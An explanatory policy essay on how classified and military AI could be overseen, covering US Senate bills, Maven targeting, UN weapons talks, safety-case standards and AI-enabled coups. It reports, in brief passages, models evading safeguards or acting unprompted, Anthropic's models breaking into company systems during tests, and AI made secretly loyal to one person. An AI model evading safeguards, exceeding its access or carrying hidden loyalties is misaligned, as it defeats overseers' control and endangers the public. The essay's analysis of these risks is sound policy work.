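In 1994, former workers and two widows sued over Groom Lake, the secret Air Force site in Nevada also known as Area 51, alleging that toxic waste had been burned there in open pits. The EPA then inspected the site. In 1995 President Clinton exempted it from any waste law that would require it to disclose classified information to unauthorised people, but left its other duties in place. The EPA was therefore able to inspect the site without revealing its secrets, but the public cannot tell whether the inspections made it safer. In *Kasza v. Browner* (1998), an appeals court ended the workers' case because a trial would have exposed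 state secrets.

Inspectors with security clearance can still miss a problem, as happened in Britain. A senior judge, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, oversees the intelligence agencies with staff who can read their secret files. In 2023 the tribunal that hears complaints against the agencies ruled that between 2014 and 2019 MI5, the domestic security service, had broken legal limits on keeping intercepted data and had failed to tell the people who approved its warrants. Inspectors of classified AI would need to run some tests themselves, because an agency can leave its worst results out of a report.

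In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill requiring companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million to file confidential reports, according to Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026). The companies would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model. They would also disclose past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without a prompt, and certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate. Banks justifies the reports by the threat of spying, arguing that adversaries are trying to "exploit any weak link".

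The bill would give the Pentagon information it may now lack. But the Pentagon is the customer, not an outside regulator, and the bill does not cover models the government builds itself. A contractor such as Anthropic can also report only what it is able to see. The House's defence bill would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities inside the department, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). Neither bill would send in outside inspectors with security clearance.

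### Speed

Defence Secretary Hegseth's claim that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment" can be true in a war. Suppose a new air-defence model would save ten lives a month and a full test would delay it by three months, so that thirty people would die because of the delay. If the test has a 20 per cent chance of revealing a fault that would otherwise kill 200 people, it saves forty lives on average and justifies the delay. If the chance is 10 per cent, it saves only twenty on average, fewer than the thirty lost to the delay.

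Even lawmakers who want limits accept part of this argument. The *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, a bill Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, begins by declaring that the United States "must aggressively adopt" AI in its armed forces.

Critics reply that speed also kills people, and at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 they warned that AI targeting may outpace the people who have to check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Just Security reports that US forces selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran, ten times as many as they could process before they had the Maven system. That averages one target every 86 seconds, although analysts working in parallel could each have spent longer. A strike in that period hit an elementary school in Minab. Nobody has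 publicly blamed an AI error, and news reports suggest that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence.

The need for speed is also a much weaker reason for an exemption in peacetime. A commander under attack may have to use an untested system immediately, but an office that wants a newer chatbot can usually wait.

A temporary waiver, promptly reported to the legislature, would allow for real emergencies. Slotkin's bill would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons for lethal force without appropriate human judgment and supervision. The defence secretary could personally waive this ban for one system for up to a year, and renew the waiver. He would have to certify in writing that extraordinary circumstances required it and that the weapon was no more likely than trained operators to act against the commander's intent. Congress would receive the certification within five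 days, while Section 1061 allows 30 days for notices about the existing directive.

The secretary would also have to send Congress the results of realistic tests, so his waiver would lift the requirement for human judgment but not the duty to test. The waiver could help in a war in which the enemy jams the radio links between drones and their operators, but it would not help a commander who urgently needs an untested weapon.

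The comparison with human operators is hard to apply. In early trials, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent, but Maven's score fell to 30 per cent in snow. A fair test would have to cover all the conditions in which forces might use a system. People and models with the same average error rate can also differ in whether their errors happen together. If a hundred operators each make mistakes in 2 per cent of cases, their mistakes will mostly happen at different times, but if a model fails only in snow, and it snows on 2 per cent of missions, a hundred drones running that model could all fail on the same day.

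Other senators would allow other kinds of flexibility:

| Bill | Flexibility for the Pentagon | Role of Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | One-year renewable waiver for a lethal autonomous weapon | Receives notice within five days |
| Coons and Reed | Exemption for some systems that humans supervise continuously and that the secretary finds "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives | Receives notice and can object |
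| Gillibrand (June 2026) | Delay in reporting some high-consequence AI if immediate disclosure could endanger national security | Receives notice later |

The Senate committee's defence bill includes Slotkin's bans but not her waiver. According to Responsible Statecraft, she took the inclusion of her text as a sign that both parties wanted "reasonable and not overly dictatorial limits". A ban without a waiver is stricter on paper, but in an emergency officials might decide that a weapon already involved "appropriate" human judgment. Congress might never hear of that decision, whereas a waiver would at least leave a record.

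Evidence from other fields shows that a time limit alone does little. Presidents have repeatedly renewed the one-year exemption for Groom Lake since 1995. Emergency authorisation of medicines has worked better in at least one case. The US Food and Drug Administration allowed hospitals to use hydroxychloroquine against Covid-19 in March 2020 and withdrew permission in June, after trials suggested that the drug did not work. The regulator could act quickly because researchers kept collecting data while the drug was in use. A waiver for military AI would probably also need to require continued data collection, with renewal depending on the tests that officials had postponed.

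### Command and sovereignty

One argument for exempting the military is that decisions about weapons should rest with people who are accountable for the results. Voters can remove a president who runs a war badly, but not an inspector who blocks a weapon. If soldiers died for lack of that weapon, their commander would still have to answer for the deaths. Courts take this argument seriously. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the US Supreme Court lifted limits on the Navy's use of sonar near whales during training, and wrote that judges should give "great deference to the professional judgment of military authorities".

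Legislators are elected too, so a regulator they create has democratic authority. Some safety rules also protect military command. The *AI GUARDRAILS ACT 1 PAGER* (2026) from Senator Slotkin's office argues that some command decisions are "too risky and too consequential for machines to decide". A general who cannot predict or stop a weapon has lost some control over his forces, even if he has legal authority over them.

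Lawmakers could give an outside body power to inspect a system, report on it and halt its release until its developer fixes a fault, and still respect military command by giving that body no say over targets, operations or weapons purchases. The president could overrule it, but only personally, in writing and with notice to Congress. Congress has already let outsiders give military sites binding orders in one field, hazardous waste, where the 1992 act on federal facilities allows civilian regulators to issue orders and fines.

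A weaker version would let the body only recommend changes. This version fits most easily with military command, and it can work if officials fear embarrassment. The nuclear safety board and the board that investigates air crashes have only this power, but they have been able to publish much of what they found. A body that examined classified AI would often have to send its advice in secret to the same officials who wanted the system in service.

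An overseer that can only make recommendations is therefore unlikely to be enough for classified AI. It seems most important to give the overseer binding powers to see any system and its test results, and to delay a system's first use. An order to stop using a system in the middle of a battle would be much harder to justify, because switching it off could be as dangerous as leaving it on.

The closest military precedent is Britain's Military Aviation Authority. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. A review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the government to set up the authority in 2010. It can refuse or withdraw safety approvals, and it is independent of the officers who fly the aircraft. It is part of the defence ministry, so it is not an outside regulator, and no study has isolated its effect on accidents. Still, it shows that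 armed forces can keep fighting while someone outside the operational chain of command decides whether their equipment is safe.

None of the Senate bills would give an outside body such power over AI, although Coons and Reed would let Congress object to some exemptions. Advocates have concentrated on turning the Pentagon's own rules into law. *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the Pentagon can rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons "anytime, with no vote in Congress". *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published on 22 October 2026 by the Center for American Progress, a liberal research institute, calls for "robust guardrails" in the next defence act. A statute would stop a defence secretary from dropping the rules, but the secretary's own staff would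 still enforce most of them.

### Existing military law

EU lawmakers called international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for military AI. That law already requires commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions before an attack. Those who deliberately break these rules can go to prison, a more serious threat than a fine on an AI company. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful to use. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

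These rules mainly govern what an army does to its enemies and to civilians in a war. A weapons review assesses whether forces could lawfully use a weapon, but not normally whether a thief could copy a model's weights or whether the model might attack outside computers during a test. A model that plans supplies or searches intercepted calls may not count as a weapon. The laws of war do not cover a peacetime laboratory accident, and an honest mistake in wartime is seldom a crime. Just Security adds that responsibility is harder to establish when harm comes from a mix of bad data, software errors and human misjudgment.

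The answer is to keep the existing reviews and add duties to test for accidents and report them. Lawmakers would have to decide which systems these duties cover, since many bills deal mainly with weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose covering systems that depend on machine learning that creates particular risks, such as failing in unfamiliar places, and that also contribute to targeting or to decisions about lethal force, even if they only advise a person. This definition would include Maven but leave out older weapons that follow simple, predictable rules. It would also leave out surveillance and most cyber tools, so it is too narrow to replace all civilian duties. No government has tried it, so its effect on safety is unknown.

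### The UN talks after November 2026

Governments are trying to add to the laws of war through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that on 21 November 2026 the treaty's 128 member countries agreed to begin "the elaboration of an international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, for which they have two years. The conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thoni, said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and accepted "elaborate" instead. The work should settle which weapons the law already forbids and which it allows but could regulate.

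The countries did not decide whether the result will be binding. Midway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters of a treaty in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But decisions need consensus, so a few opponents can block a treaty, and the United States and Russia are reluctant. The campaign called the outcome "watered-down". During the conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross urged governments in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act immediately to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

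Even a binding agreement would do little about the harms that civilian AI laws address, because it would concern weapons and probably not cover the security of model weights or an intelligence agency's chatbot. The convention also has no inspectors. An agreement could still help indirectly, because governments that accept a duty to keep control of their weapons would need a way to test whether they can.

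### Khlaaf and Myers West on safety-critical standards

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that military AI should meet the standards engineers already have for systems whose failure can kill people, such as reactors and aircraft. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry.

Khlaaf and Myers West begin with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the first atomic bombs and later on civilian nuclear power. Starr held that technical experts should measure how likely a system is to cause harm, while society, through its elected institutions, should decide how much risk to accept. He suggested that nuclear power should expose nobody to more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, roughly the risk of ordinary life. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies now both measure their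 models' risks and choose the limits, and that they justify loose limits by pointing to a race with China. The United States kept strict nuclear standards during the Cold War, so Khlaaf and Myers West see no reason for a new arms race to excuse weaker standards.

Once society has set a limit, a developer has to show that its system stays within it. The usual method is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for one particular use in one setting. Khlaaf and Myers West stress the particular use, noting that aviation regulators certify a specific aircraft design for specific conditions rather than "vehicles" in general. A model's high score on general puzzles is likewise poor evidence that it can pick out targets. They criticise the Pentagon for evaluating general capabilities when its own system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, already sets out how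 to find and reduce hazards.

As an example of numerical limits, they give the four "safety integrity levels" that engineers use for protective equipment. Applied to the 13,000 targets that US forces struck in Iran with Maven's help, the levels would mean:

| Level | Chance of failure per use | Failures in 13,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–10% | 130–1,300 |
| 2 | 0.1–1% | 13–130 |
| 3 | 0.01–0.1% | 1.3–13 |
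| 4 | 0.001–0.01% | 0.13–1.3 |

The limit would apply to the whole process, including the people who check the software. If a model is wrong 40 per cent of the time, as Maven was in its early tank trials, and analysts catch nine out of ten mistakes, the final error rate is 4 per cent, which would just meet level 1. Analysts who trust the software too much would catch fewer mistakes.

Proving a low failure rate takes many tests. If the true rate is p, the chance of passing n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below p, a tester needs about 3/p tests with no failures. That is 300 tests for a limit of 1 per cent and 30,000 for 0.01 per cent. Retraining the model can make the old results unreliable, so strict limits would conflict with Hegseth's wish to adopt new models within 30 days.

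Slotkin's bill relies on comparisons with human performance. Khlaaf and Myers West reject such comparisons because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. They are right that an average can hide the worst failures, but a fixed limit can also do harm. If analysts are wrong 5 per cent of the time and a model 3 per cent, a limit of 1 per cent would exclude the model and leave the less accurate analysts in place. A sensible rule might require a system to do at least as well as people and limit how many failures can happen at once.

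In 2026 Anthropic's models broke into real companies' systems during tests, so testing for dangerous abilities and autonomous behaviour is now an ordinary precaution. Khlaaf and Myers West dismissed fears about both as speculative in 2025, and that part of their argument is now less convincing. Such tests belong alongside the ones they recommend.

Safety cases can also fail. The Nimrod had one, and Haddon-Cave's review called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The safety case assumed from the start that the old aircraft was safe, and it missed the fault that destroyed it. Standards of this kind have a long record in aviation and nuclear power, but no published study has tested whether they make military AI safer. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves accept that agreeing on limits could take years or decades.

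### Officials who misuse exempt systems to hold power

The American and Chinese studies of public bodies concern harm that managers mostly did not want, such as pollution and workers' deaths. Officials might also do harm deliberately, by using an exempt system to spy on opponents, rig an election or stay in office illegally. Fines and lost promotions would be weak deterrents, because officials who succeeded would control the bodies that impose them. A model built for these purposes could also pass every test of accuracy and reliability.

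Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe the danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought. A leader who wants to seize power usually needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. AI that can do their work removes the need for their cooperation. Developers might also make the AI secretly loyal to one person, which ordinary users would not notice. No such coup has happened, so the argument is based on how power has worked in the past and on what AI may soon be able to do.

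Internal rules offer little protection if the person at the top misuses the system. Slotkin's bill partly addresses this. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI to track or profile people in the United States without a specific legal basis, and the secretary could not waive that ban or the ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons. The Senate committee's bill also restricts domestic surveillance, but Liang finds its protections less specific than those in other Democratic proposals.

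Secret oversight by cleared inspectors is a better safeguard against accidents than against abuse by the government that employs them. A secret US court and the congressional intelligence committees knew that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and the programme continued for years. After a leak made it public in 2013, an appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised it. Reports to members of opposition parties, records that officials cannot delete and a way for staff to refuse illegal orders would do more to prevent abuse, but none of these has been proven to work with AI.

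### State-owned companies

None of the four arguments gives much reason to exempt a state-owned company that sells AI to the public. Its products are not secret, it does not fight wars, and its customers can buy from private rivals. Since 2005 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, has recommended in its *Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (last revised in 2024) that state-owned companies doing business in a market follow the same general laws, taxes and regulations as their private competitors. It also recommends that governments separate the office that owns a company from the one that regulates it, and that they not give the company cheap finance that its rivals cannot get.

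The OECD designed these principles for fair competition, but they suit safety as well. Applying the same laws to state-owned and private companies rules out a statutory exemption, putting ownership and regulation in separate offices makes selective enforcement less likely, and financing on market terms makes the company less able to rely on the state to cover its losses. The guidelines are not binding, and China is not an OECD member. The CPTPP, a trade agreement whose members include Japan, Canada and the UK, has a binding version of one principle, which requires regulators to treat state-owned and private companies impartially. China applied to join the agreement in 2021.

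The EU's AI Act and China's rules on public AI services already follow the first principle. Chinese securities and pollution cases show that wording rules equally is not enough when regulators depend on the companies they inspect. The evidence is better for pressuring the people in charge, as China did when it made state firms' managers personally accountable.

Some state-owned companies also work for the army or the intelligence services. The OECD asks companies that combine commercial and public tasks to account for the costs of each separately. An AI law could separate the two kinds of work in the same way, so that a telephone company's military contract would not exempt the chatbot it sells to its subscribers.
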